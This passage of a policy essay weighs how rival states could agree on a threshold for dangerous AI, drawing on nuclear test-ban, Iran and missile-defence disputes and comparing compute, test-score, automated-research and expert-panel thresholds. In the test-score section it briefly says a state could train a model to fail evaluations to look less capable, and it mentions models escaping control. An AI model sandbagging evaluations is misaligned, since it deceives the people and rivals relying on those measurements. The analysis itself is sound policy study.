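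MIRI informally describes two exercises, one based on AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and the other apparently Intelligence Rising. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued more slowly, and the author had not yet seen sabotage or even airstrikes halt AI development altogether. MIRI calls this "obviously a limited sample" and gives no counts. If real states behaved this way, they would sabotage each other routinely, whether or not a rival had crossed a threshold, and a state would gain little by showing that it was still far from one.

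The RAND sessions described earlier left more room for disagreement, because participants brought their own understanding of AGI. But all the participants were advising the same government, so the sessions could not show how a rival would interpret that government's behaviour. A closer test would give the American and Chinese teams different secret briefings on where the danger begins, then let one team disclose how far it is from that point.

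## How rival states have handled disputed thresholds in arms control

For half a century, governments have argued over how large a nuclear test may be, what counts as a nuclear explosion, how fast a defensive missile may fly and how close a state may come to having a bomb. In each dispute, one government accused or suspected another of crossing a threshold that the other set or measured differently.

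### 150 kilotons and the rock beneath Nevada

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two governments did not base this limit on a shared view of which tests were dangerous. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because he had learned overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower.

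Van der Vink and Paine think that the 150-kiloton test limit appealed to Washington mainly because it barely affected the American weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large tests in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an isolated site in the Arctic. The limit took effect only in 1976, so both sides had nearly two years to test bigger warheads first.

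Each government planned to check the other's tests by seismology. An analyst measures the magnitude M of the seismic waves and works back to the yield q with a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

The United States had derived A and B from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, explains that the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy from an explosion, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. Without a correction, a Soviet explosion therefore looked much larger than an American one of the same yield. American scientists had already encountered this problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

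In 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977, the Air Force's scientific panel conceded that the yield estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, half a correction leaves a large error. For illustration, if yield estimates for the Soviet site were too high by the same factor as those for the Alaskan site, a 150-kiloton test would still look like 290 kilotons after half the correction. From 1981 to 1990, the US executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

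Some American critics opposed any correction for geology in estimating the yields of Soviet tests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration adopted the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, and that it made tests of about 300 kilotons appear to comply with the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the claims of Soviet cheating to a failure to account for geology. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures support Evernden and Marsh. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, but so did about the same number of American tests when analysts applied the same methods.

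Even with the right correction, random error remained. Officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 might therefore really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of appearing to exceed 600. A cheat could not choose the direction of the error. Analysts could also shrink it by combining independent methods. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

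F = K^(1/√Z),

so two methods with a factor of 2 give 1.6, and three give 1.5.

Each side could have removed most of the bias by calibrating its estimates against reliable yields for a few of the other's tests. The treaty's protocol provided for an exchange of this data, but only after ratification. The Senate withheld its consent partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. This delayed the data that might have settled their doubts, and the two governments did not complete the exchange until June 1988.

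In 1987, specialists from US and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to break the deadlock. The resulting plan, described in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, was for one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, with both sides measuring each on site. The Reagan administration favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which the explosion's shock wave crushes a cable buried about ten metres away. CORRTEX put the yield of the 1988 Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, but US officials insisted that the test had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that readings from distant Soviet seismic stations, a kind of evidence Washington distrusted, had put the yield at 140 kilotons.

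The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with bringing about ratification on 11 December 1990, when the treaty entered into force. Van der Vink and Paine put more weight on politics, arguing that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to continue testing and that the argument over measurement held off pressure for a complete ban. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it cannot detect secret tests. Neither author was a detached observer, since Van der Vink had directed the study for Congress and Paine worked for an environmental group that opposed testing. But seismology alone does not easily explain why the executive branch kept up its accusations after several reviews had found no technical basis for them.

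The United States and China could likewise run the same tests on the same AI model and compare results. But each explosion in 1988 had a yield that did not depend on the instruments, so if measurements differed, the two sides could look for an error and correct it. General capability is not a physical quantity like yield. If an American and a Chinese test suite rank a model differently, both may be working properly but sampling different skills.

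### A weapon, or the ability to build one

Israel and the United States both said they would not accept an Iranian nuclear weapon, but they disagreed about how early they would have to act. In January 2012, the US Defense Secretary, Leon Panetta, said the American red line was Iran developing a weapon, while Israeli leaders drew theirs at the ability to build one. They differed partly because American bombs could reach buried sites that Israel's could not, so Israel expected to lose its chance to act before the United States did. Its defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity".

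Benjamin Netanyahu set out a specific limit on Iran's nuclear programme at the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2012, when he drew a red line near the top of a cartoon bomb. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb. This uranium contains about 20 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and Iran would have to enrich it further to make a weapon. Netanyahu expected Iran to have enough by the summer of 2013. He based the limit on enrichment because it needs large plants that outsiders can see, whereas Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom.

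Iran never accepted this line, but over the next year it kept its stock of the material below about 240 kilograms, the amount analysts associated with the line, by converting some of the uranium into a form suited to reactor fuel. It is uncertain whether the speech caused this, since Iran also had a use for the fuel. Because the line was set in kilograms, Iran could at least see where Israel's tolerance supposedly ended, and Israel could see that Iran had stayed below it.

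The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent and Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms for 15 years. American officials said the agreement's limits would together keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran denied wanting a bomb, so the two sides settled on these limits without agreeing on what the danger was. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, whose government was not a party, objected that the limits would expire and leave Iran with a large enrichment industry. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to reach the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

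On 25 March 2025, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its Supreme Leader had not reauthorized the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Iran had therefore not crossed the American threshold of 2012, but it had probably crossed Israel's. The American threshold was also shifting. In May, the US envoy Steve Witkoff called enrichment itself a red line, an earlier threshold than the one Netanyahu had drawn at the UN.

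Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. At the time, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The governments disagreed about what Iran was doing as well as where the threshold lay. Israel said it had evidence of recent work on a weapon, and Trump dismissed Gabbard's assessment.

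In 2012 the United States was concerned with whether Iran was seeking a nuclear weapon. Iran said it was not, and US intelligence broadly agreed. Israel was also concerned with how quickly Iran could build one if it changed its mind, which Iran's assurance did not address. International inspectors measured Iran's stockpile, which did bear on that question, but their figures were alarming because they were accurate. Once Iran had passed the point Israel considered dangerous, it could reassure Israel only by giving up material or equipment.

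After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. On 27 February 2026, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating talks, said that Iran was willing to stop stockpiling enriched uranium. This addressed Israel's fear much more directly than a promise not to build a bomb, but the inspectors could no longer say how much 60 per cent uranium Iran had or where it was. The next day, while talks were still under way, the United States and Israel attacked again, this time with aims that went well beyond the nuclear programme.

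Inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment, and use physics to calculate how much work remains before it is usable in a weapon. They could count the chips in a data centre, but they would have no comparable law for calculating how far those chips were from automating AI research.

### A speed for missile defences

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range, or strategic, missiles. It did not restrict theatre defences, which protect troops and allies against shorter-range missiles, as long as neither side gave them the ability to counter strategic missiles or tested them "in an ABM mode". The treaty defined neither condition. In 1978, the two governments agreed on a definition of "in an ABM mode" but kept it classified.

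Technology then blurred the distinction between strategic and theatre missiles. In 1972, the superpowers counted a Soviet submarine-launched missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. By the 1990s, China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. An American defence designed to stop the Chinese missile might therefore have fallen under the treaty and had some chance of stopping a Russian strategic missile.

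Washington wanted to judge a defence by what it had demonstrated in tests. Moscow feared what American interceptors might be able to do even if nobody had tested them that way. Each side proposed numbers to match, and in 1997 they compromised:

| | First US proposal | Russian proposal | 1997 terms, slower interceptors | 1997 terms, faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed of target in tests | 5 km/s | 3 km/s | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
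| Top range of target in tests | None | 3,500 km | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Top speed of interceptor | None | 3 km/s | 3 km/s | None |
| Numbers and locations | No limit | Limits | Assurances | Assurances |
| Does meeting the terms settle compliance? | Yes | Not stated | Yes | No, each state judges its own system |

The numbers had some basis in physics, since China's missile reached about 5 kilometres per second and modern strategic missiles at least 7. They also suited existing programmes. The US Army's most advanced theatre interceptor flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second, just inside the limit for automatic approval. The Navy's planned interceptors would fly at more than 4, so Washington refused to let Russia cap the speed of every system.

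In the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), the parties "deemed" a slower system that met the test limits to have no strategic capability, regardless of what it could actually do. The commission's second statement covered faster interceptors, which worried Russia most. It set the same limits on targets and banned basing in space, where the parties thought it too hard to tell the two kinds of defence apart. But it did not settle whether a system that obeyed these rules complied with the treaty, and the disagreement persisted. The Congressional Research Service reports that some Russian observers thought both sides would have to agree before the United States deployed such a system, while the Clinton administration insisted that Russia had no veto.

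The parties tried to make up for this by sharing information. They agreed to announce tests in advance, exchange technical data every year and give assurances that deployments would not pose a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces. In a joint statement printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997), Clinton and Boris Yeltsin also declared that neither side planned land- or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5. Either side could change its plans, but because the statement gave speeds, Russian analysts could do their own calculations without accepting the American view of what made a defence strategic. Some members of Congress feared that Washington would hold back its own programmes to avoid announcing a change.

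The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the agreements on 26 September 1997. The agreements could take effect only together with a memorandum that made the four former Soviet republics parties to the ABM Treaty. The Clinton administration waited for Russia's parliament to approve START II, a separate arms reduction treaty, before sending the agreements to the Senate. The parliament approved START II in April 2000, but the agreements never entered into force, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The thresholds of 5 kilometres per second and 3,500 kilometres were not the main obstacle, as the House of Representatives had tried to write them into American law in 1995 and many of the agreements' opponents objected to having an ABM Treaty at all.

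Changing an interceptor's speed usually takes new hardware and flight tests, but an AI model can gain abilities from better software around it, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. A limit based on demonstrated performance would therefore go out of date more easily for AI than for interceptors.

### Zero yield

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but deliberately leaves "explosion" undefined. In the article-by-article analysis that accompanied the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1997), the US government says it thought a definition unnecessary and probably "problematic".

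The five recognized nuclear powers argued for years over what size of nuclear test, if any, the test-ban treaty should allow. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States wanted to treat anything up to the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT as zero, and China refused. In August 1995, France gave up its push for a permitted level, and a day later Clinton committed the United States to a "true zero yield" ban. Unlike any other limit, zero left no room to ask a state that had accepted it to accept slightly more.

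Zero yield still needs an interpretation, because weapons laboratories experiment on nuclear material in ways that fall just short of an explosion. Kimball (2019), in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*, explains that the usual criterion is whether an experiment produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. The ban prohibits "supercritical" experiments, which do, and allows "subcritical" ones, which do not.

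Some American critics doubt that Russia ever accepted the zero-yield reading of the test ban treaty. Republican appointees to a congressional commission complained in 2009 that there was "no agreed definition". The Daily Signal similarly objected that State Department fact sheets from 2011 relied on diplomats' statements to fill a gap in the treaty's text. In May 2019, General Robert Ashley, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not observing zero yield and had not affirmed the phrase.

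Kimball leads the Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty, but the record he cites is strong evidence of what the treaty means. The chief US negotiator testified under oath in 1999 that Russia and the other nuclear powers had committed themselves to banning even the slightest yield. In 2017, a Russian deputy foreign minister co-wrote an article saying that the treaty banned explosions "whatever the yield". Ashley admitted that he did not know of it.

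The evidence on compliance is much less clear. A senior US official told Congress in December 2015 that only North Korea had conducted tests with a nuclear yield this century. In June 2019, the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had also done so, but gave no dates or evidence. The 2020 US compliance report, which the European Leadership Network quotes, found Russian experiments inconsistent with "the US' 'zero-yield' standard". That wording left unclear whether Washington thought Russia had broken a common rule or had never shared it.

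In February 2026, the United States also accused China of conducting a test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, report that the treaty's monitoring network had registered two very small seismic events there, 12 seconds apart. Both were well below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the network can confidently judge a cause. That is more than 250,000 times the 4 pounds that China once refused to call zero. China denied the charge, and the organization that runs the network could not investigate further, because on-site inspections begin only when the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by nine more states, including the United States, China and Russia. As with the Threshold Test Ban's protocol, the dispute makes ratification less likely, and without ratification the inspections that could settle it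 cannot begin.

The suspicion has already had consequences. In October 2025, Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries' programmes, and his officials later cited the alleged Russian and Chinese tests. Kimball argues that explosions this small have little military value for experienced nuclear powers. If he is right, the ban is stricter than the danger requires, and much of the dispute is over violations that would hardly affect the balance of power.

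Like the zero-yield limit on nuclear tests, full automation of AI research sets a threshold at zero, in this case zero humans, but it is harder to apply. A chain reaction either sustains itself or does not, even if nobody outside can tell, while it takes judgement to decide whether a researcher who approves an AI's plans every morning is directing the work.

### Agreement without a shared theory

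None of these agreements rested on a shared view of what was dangerous. The United States and Russia still disagreed in 1997 about what made a defence threatening, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 while denying that the programme posed any threat. A number did not have to be right to be enough for agreement when both sides gave up little by accepting it, or when one side compensated the other for its restraint, as the six powers did by lifting sanctions on Iran.

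Reassurance was harder to achieve. The 150-kiloton limit was only weakly connected to any military danger, so Washington could learn little about the balance of power from Soviet compliance. The limits on Iran were more closely connected to the danger, and inspectors could check them. But the limits did not satisfy Israel, which was not a party to the agreement and did not accept the level of risk it allowed. An AGI threshold agreed between Washington and Beijing could likewise fail to reassure a third power.

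The two sides needed a common way to measure, but it could come late. American officials misread Soviet tests for years without anyone coming close to an attack. The delay was tolerable because a test at 160 kilotons, or even 300, would not have disarmed the United States. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive military edge from AI within months would be much less willing to wait for an agreed way to measure it.

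A shared theory would be most useful when the technology changes. By the 1990s, the 1,400-kilometre missile from 1972 was a poor guide to what counted as strategic. The United States and Russia had no agreed principle for choosing a new figure, and negotiating that figure took them about four years. At the pace of AI development in 2026, a threshold could become obsolete before such a negotiation ended.

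## Candidate common definitions compared

Two governments could base a common threshold for dangerous AI on the amount of computation used in training, a score on agreed tests, an activity such as AI research without human direction, an effect such as a specified speed-up of that research, or the verdict of an expert panel. A good threshold would cover what each government fears and give both the same result when they measured it. It would also leave a rival time to react, be hard to game, stay meaningful as the technology changed, and exclude most ordinary AI work. The table rates each candidate roughly on these six points.

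| Threshold | Covers the fears | Same result for both | Early enough | Hard to game | Ages well | Spares ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Indirectly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Test score | Partly | Partly | Uncertain | No | Partly | Depends on the score chosen |
| AI research without human direction | Loss of control, runaway progress | Only with inside access | No | No | Yes | Yes, for now |
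| Speed-up of research | Runaway progress | Only with an agreed baseline | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Military capability | Domination | Hardly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Expert panel | Depends on its mandate | Yes, if both accept it | Only if it can act unprompted | Depends on its members | Yes | Depends on its mandate |

### Training compute

Lawmakers already use compute thresholds, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators applying the EU AI Act presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education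 (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A federal bill described in the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) would also use 10^26. In California and New York, crossing the threshold triggers publishing and reporting duties, which are much milder than sabotage.

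A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but learns the model's test scores only afterwards. Outsiders can estimate this compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. In doing so, the department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it and how easily others can verify this.

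The counting rules still differ. The EU counts only floating-point operations, while California and New York also count integer operations, so a developer that trained partly in integer arithmetic could report different totals under EU and state law. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page includes computation used to generate artificial training data, which neither state law mentions. Two governments could easily settle such details if they noticed them.

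It is harder to keep a compute threshold up to date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C₀ operations will take, after t years,

C₀ / g^t.

The table shows what happens to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today if efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
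|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A capability that first took California's threshold of 10^26 would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in just over two years at the threefold rate, or about 15 months at the sixfold rate. After two years, a state that kept every training run just under 10^26 could build what would once have taken 9 × 10^26 at the threefold rate, or 3.6 × 10^27 at the sixfold rate. California's legislators anticipated something like this when they wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need further laws.

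The EU Act tells the Commission to amend its threshold as technology develops. Two rival governments would have to agree on every amendment. Neither would know how fast the other's training efficiency was improving (g), because developers guard their methods, so their disagreement about the danger point would become a disagreement about efficiency. If they lowered the threshold threefold a year while one side secretly improved its efficiency sixfold a year, the capability that side could build without crossing the threshold would double every year.

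Computation used after training makes a threshold based on training computation even less reliable. A model can do better on a hard problem by working longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best, and a larger data centre can run more copies at once. If a state trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then ran copies of it in a data centre that performs 10^26 operations a month, the copies would use more than 13 times as much computation in a year as the training did, and none of it would count towards the threshold. The fleet of AI researchers that Hendrycks and Khoja fear would consist largely of copies in use. A state could therefore automate its research while staying below the threshold, at least until it trained a successor large enough to cross it.

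### The case for drawing the line early

MIRI would accept a threshold that restricts a great deal of ordinary work, because it wants to stop dangerous AI well before anyone can build it. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to monitor than research methods, and a rival that saw a violation would have time to respond. A threshold based on this hardware would also cover both domination and loss of control, since all frontier AI needs the chips.

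The main objection is that the world would forgo much of what AI could offer. SB 53 lists advances in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science among the hoped-for benefits. Barnett and Scher count slower benefits among the drawbacks of the worldwide halt they favour, and concede that it would be difficult to implement. They also propose a first step with fewer drawbacks, an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development if governments later decide to. States could build the monitoring now and give up the benefits only if they used the switch.

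Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be. If a government thought a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as a year of delay, it would support a five-year halt only if the halt lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. A government that thought a catastrophe would do only ten times as much harm as a year of delay would require a reduction of more than 50 points. These two governments would disagree about whether to draw the line early even if they had the same forecasts of AI progress.

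The halt would also affect the two states unequally. Freezing computing power at its present level would preserve the lead of whichever state had more, while an equal cap would take more from the leader. As efficiency improved, the line would also have to fall by the same factor every year to keep blocking the same capability, and it would catch more and more ordinary computing.

### Test scores

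Tests measure what a system can do, however much computation went into it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten domains drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that underlies most modern IQ tests. Each domain, such as mathematics, reasoning or vision, is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

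A rival could not judge from a score of 57 how close a system was to having the capabilities the rival feared. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI able to start a pandemic, wage cyberwar or carry out all of AI research by itself could arrive before or after AGI. Hearing is worth as many points as reasoning, so a system that could automate AI research but had no hearing could not score above 90. If the red line were set at 100, the system's owner could truthfully report that the system was not AGI.

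Two governments might also arrive at different scores. The framework describes tasks but leaves the grading to people, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. The examples include questions about who the president of the United States is and what the goals of the American civil rights movement were. China would presumably want its own version, and the two governments would then have to show that the versions were equally difficult.

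Even if they agreed on every domain score, they could combine the scores differently. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strength in one domain hide failure in another. Fourati uses a more general formula, in which sᵢ is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses:

AGIₚ = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

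When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, weak domains pull the result down more. The formula is undefined when p is 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the nth root of the n scores multiplied together. With the same underlying results, GPT-5 gets 58 when p is 1 (one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues report), 16 when p is 0 and 0 when p is −1. Fourati prefers to average the score over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24.

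GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on how zeros are handled. One of its scores is zero, so the geometric mean should be zero too. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and a number a thousand times larger would have doubled the result. The choice of formula also affects how much warning a rival gets. If a developer raised GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30 out of 100, a government using the ordinary average would see a rise of 3 points, while one using the geometric mean would see a jump from 16 to about 55.

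Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude some external tools, such as search, because these can mask a system's weaknesses. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that they give no clear rule for what to exclude. For example, they allow a model to write out its reasoning step by step, though this also uses one strength to make up for a weakness. The post warns that people might live for a century with obvious AGIs that failed the test. As with the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, a rival would care more about the system with its tools.

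Developers usually game tests by training on the questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions to catch this. A state that wanted to reassure a rival would instead want a low score, which it could get by leaving out an ability or training the model to fail. Rephrasing the questions would not expose a model trained to fail.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones found that the claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on a scale of capability levels, human psychology or the ability to learn new skills. There was too little evidence about replacing workers to judge the claim under an economic definition. One person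 chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result needs independent checking. But it suggests that if two governments chose a test for AGI, their choice would largely determine the result.

### Activities and effects

A ban on AI research without human direction would address the fear of runaway progress, and it would not need revising whenever training became cheaper. It would also allow nearly all current work, since Anthropic rated none of its own research as fully automated in August 2026. But AI could speed up research enormously while people were still involved. By the earlier formula, if AI did 90 per cent of the work almost instantly, research would go about ten times as fast. A laboratory could avoid breaching the ban indefinitely by keeping a few people in charge.

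A rival could check for automated research only from the inside. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because the threat works only if the rival can tell when the other side has crossed the line, and for automated research it would need those same inspections to tell.

A threshold based on faster research would apply to the laboratory that kept a few people in charge, but only after a delay. If two governments set the line at a fivefold speed-up sustained for six months, then by the time anyone could confirm it, the programme would have made as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years. The governments would also have to agree on what the old pace was and whether unreleased models counted, the same questions that complicated METR's measurements at Anthropic.

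A threshold defined by a specific military capability, such as the ability to find a rival's submarines, comes closest to what a government afraid of domination wants to know. It would cover almost no civilian work and would stay relevant even if AI developers changed their methods completely. But a state could hardly show how far it was from finding submarines without revealing what it knew about them, and its rival would be just as reluctant to explain what would make its submarines visible. A government that waited for proof that its rival had crossed the threshold might also lose its deterrent before getting that proof.

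The American state laws define "catastrophic risk" partly by its effects. It must be a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight. This definition is much more concrete than "AGI", but both laws exempt lawful activity by the federal government, which is what a foreign rival would worry about most.

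### What happened to the OpenAI-Microsoft panel

When no measurement satisfies both sides, they can appoint someone to judge. Microsoft and OpenAI tried this after years of dealings that depended on when OpenAI achieved AGI. Achieving it would end some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding that AGI had been achieved, and Microsoft from a late one. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

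The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a contract dispute. According to documents reported by The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to estimate than intelligence, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

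In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The terms also made the panel's verdict matter less, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. Only some rights still depended on the verdict. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, for example, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

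OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that their definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. Willison's history records no ruling by the panel. When OpenAI's president said that September that he thought the company had reached AGI, this apparently no longer affected what Microsoft was owed.

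The two companies seem to have ended their dispute by replacing the term "AGI" with dates and sums of money. Governments could do the same for some obligations, for instance by scheduling inspections for fixed dates however fast AI advanced. They could not set a date for the danger point itself, because a rival that fears domination is worried about how far the technology has advanced.

The panel's mandate would also suit rival states badly. It would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a premature claim but could not expose AGI that OpenAI had built and not declared. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason not to declare AGI, so a panel for two governments would need the power to open its own inquiries. The EU AI Act offers a partial model, since an alert from its scientific panel can lead the Commission to classify a model as high-impact regardless of its training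 compute.

Washington and Beijing would then have to decide who sat on the panel, what evidence it could see and who could change its criteria. Aguilera Briones recommends asking such questions of every definition of AGI and argues that a state that imports a definition needs the means to contest and revise it. A panel could keep up with the technology better than any fixed number. But if each government appointed half the members, the panel might reproduce their disagreement.

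### Alternatives to a single line

The two governments could instead agree on several levels, each with its own response. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already allow developers to use "multiple-tiered thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. Between states, the lowest level might require notification, the next inspections, and a higher one a pause. Training compute would work well for the lowest level, because a threshold that covered too many projects would create little more than extra paperwork.

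Graded levels can narrow the disagreement. In the earlier example, inspections let state B react faster, which moved its danger point from 50 to 70. If state A wanted to reach 65, no single line would satisfy both states before inspections began. But if A agreed to admit inspectors at 40, it could advance to 65 without alarming B.

The arrangement would depend on A keeping the inspectors. If A expelled them at 60, B's danger point would drop back to 50, which A would already have passed. Iran's suspension of inspections in 2025 shows that a state can withdraw access. The states might also find the highest level as hard to define as a single line, although by then they would have experience with the lower levels.

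Two governments could agree on a separate limit for each danger, which would let each name what worried it most. One might ask for a limit on automated research and the other for a limit on cyberattack, and each could accept the other's limit without sharing its fear. The definitions of dangerous AI that Hendrycks and colleagues offer alongside AGI could serve as a starting point, though each would need a narrower test than general intelligence does.

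AI capabilities do not advance separately. MIRI sees overlap between programming and AI research, for example, so a state could cross one line by accident while pursuing something else. More lines also create more chances for error. If each of four lines had an independent 10 per cent chance of being misread, the chance of at least one misreading would be 34 per cent. No set of fixed lines would reassure a government that feared only falling behind.

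Disclosing raw quantities would help that government. A could report its chips, its largest training runs, its results on each test and the share of research that its AI systems performed. B could compare these with its own programme or with the level it considered dangerous, and neither would have to define AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly recommend publishing a system's score in each domain as well as the total. GPT-5's total was 57, but it averaged 85 across mathematics and reasoning and scored zero on long-term memory, so rivals concerned about different abilities would see very different results.

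The two sides would still need to agree on common units and on which projects to report, and they would have to include unreleased models. As a domestic example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state exempts these summaries from its public records law. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

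A rival might assume the blacked-out parts contained what it feared. But full disclosure would give B detailed figures that could help it copy A's methods or choose what to attack. A would also learn nothing about B, which could study the figures without revealing the point at which they would alarm it.

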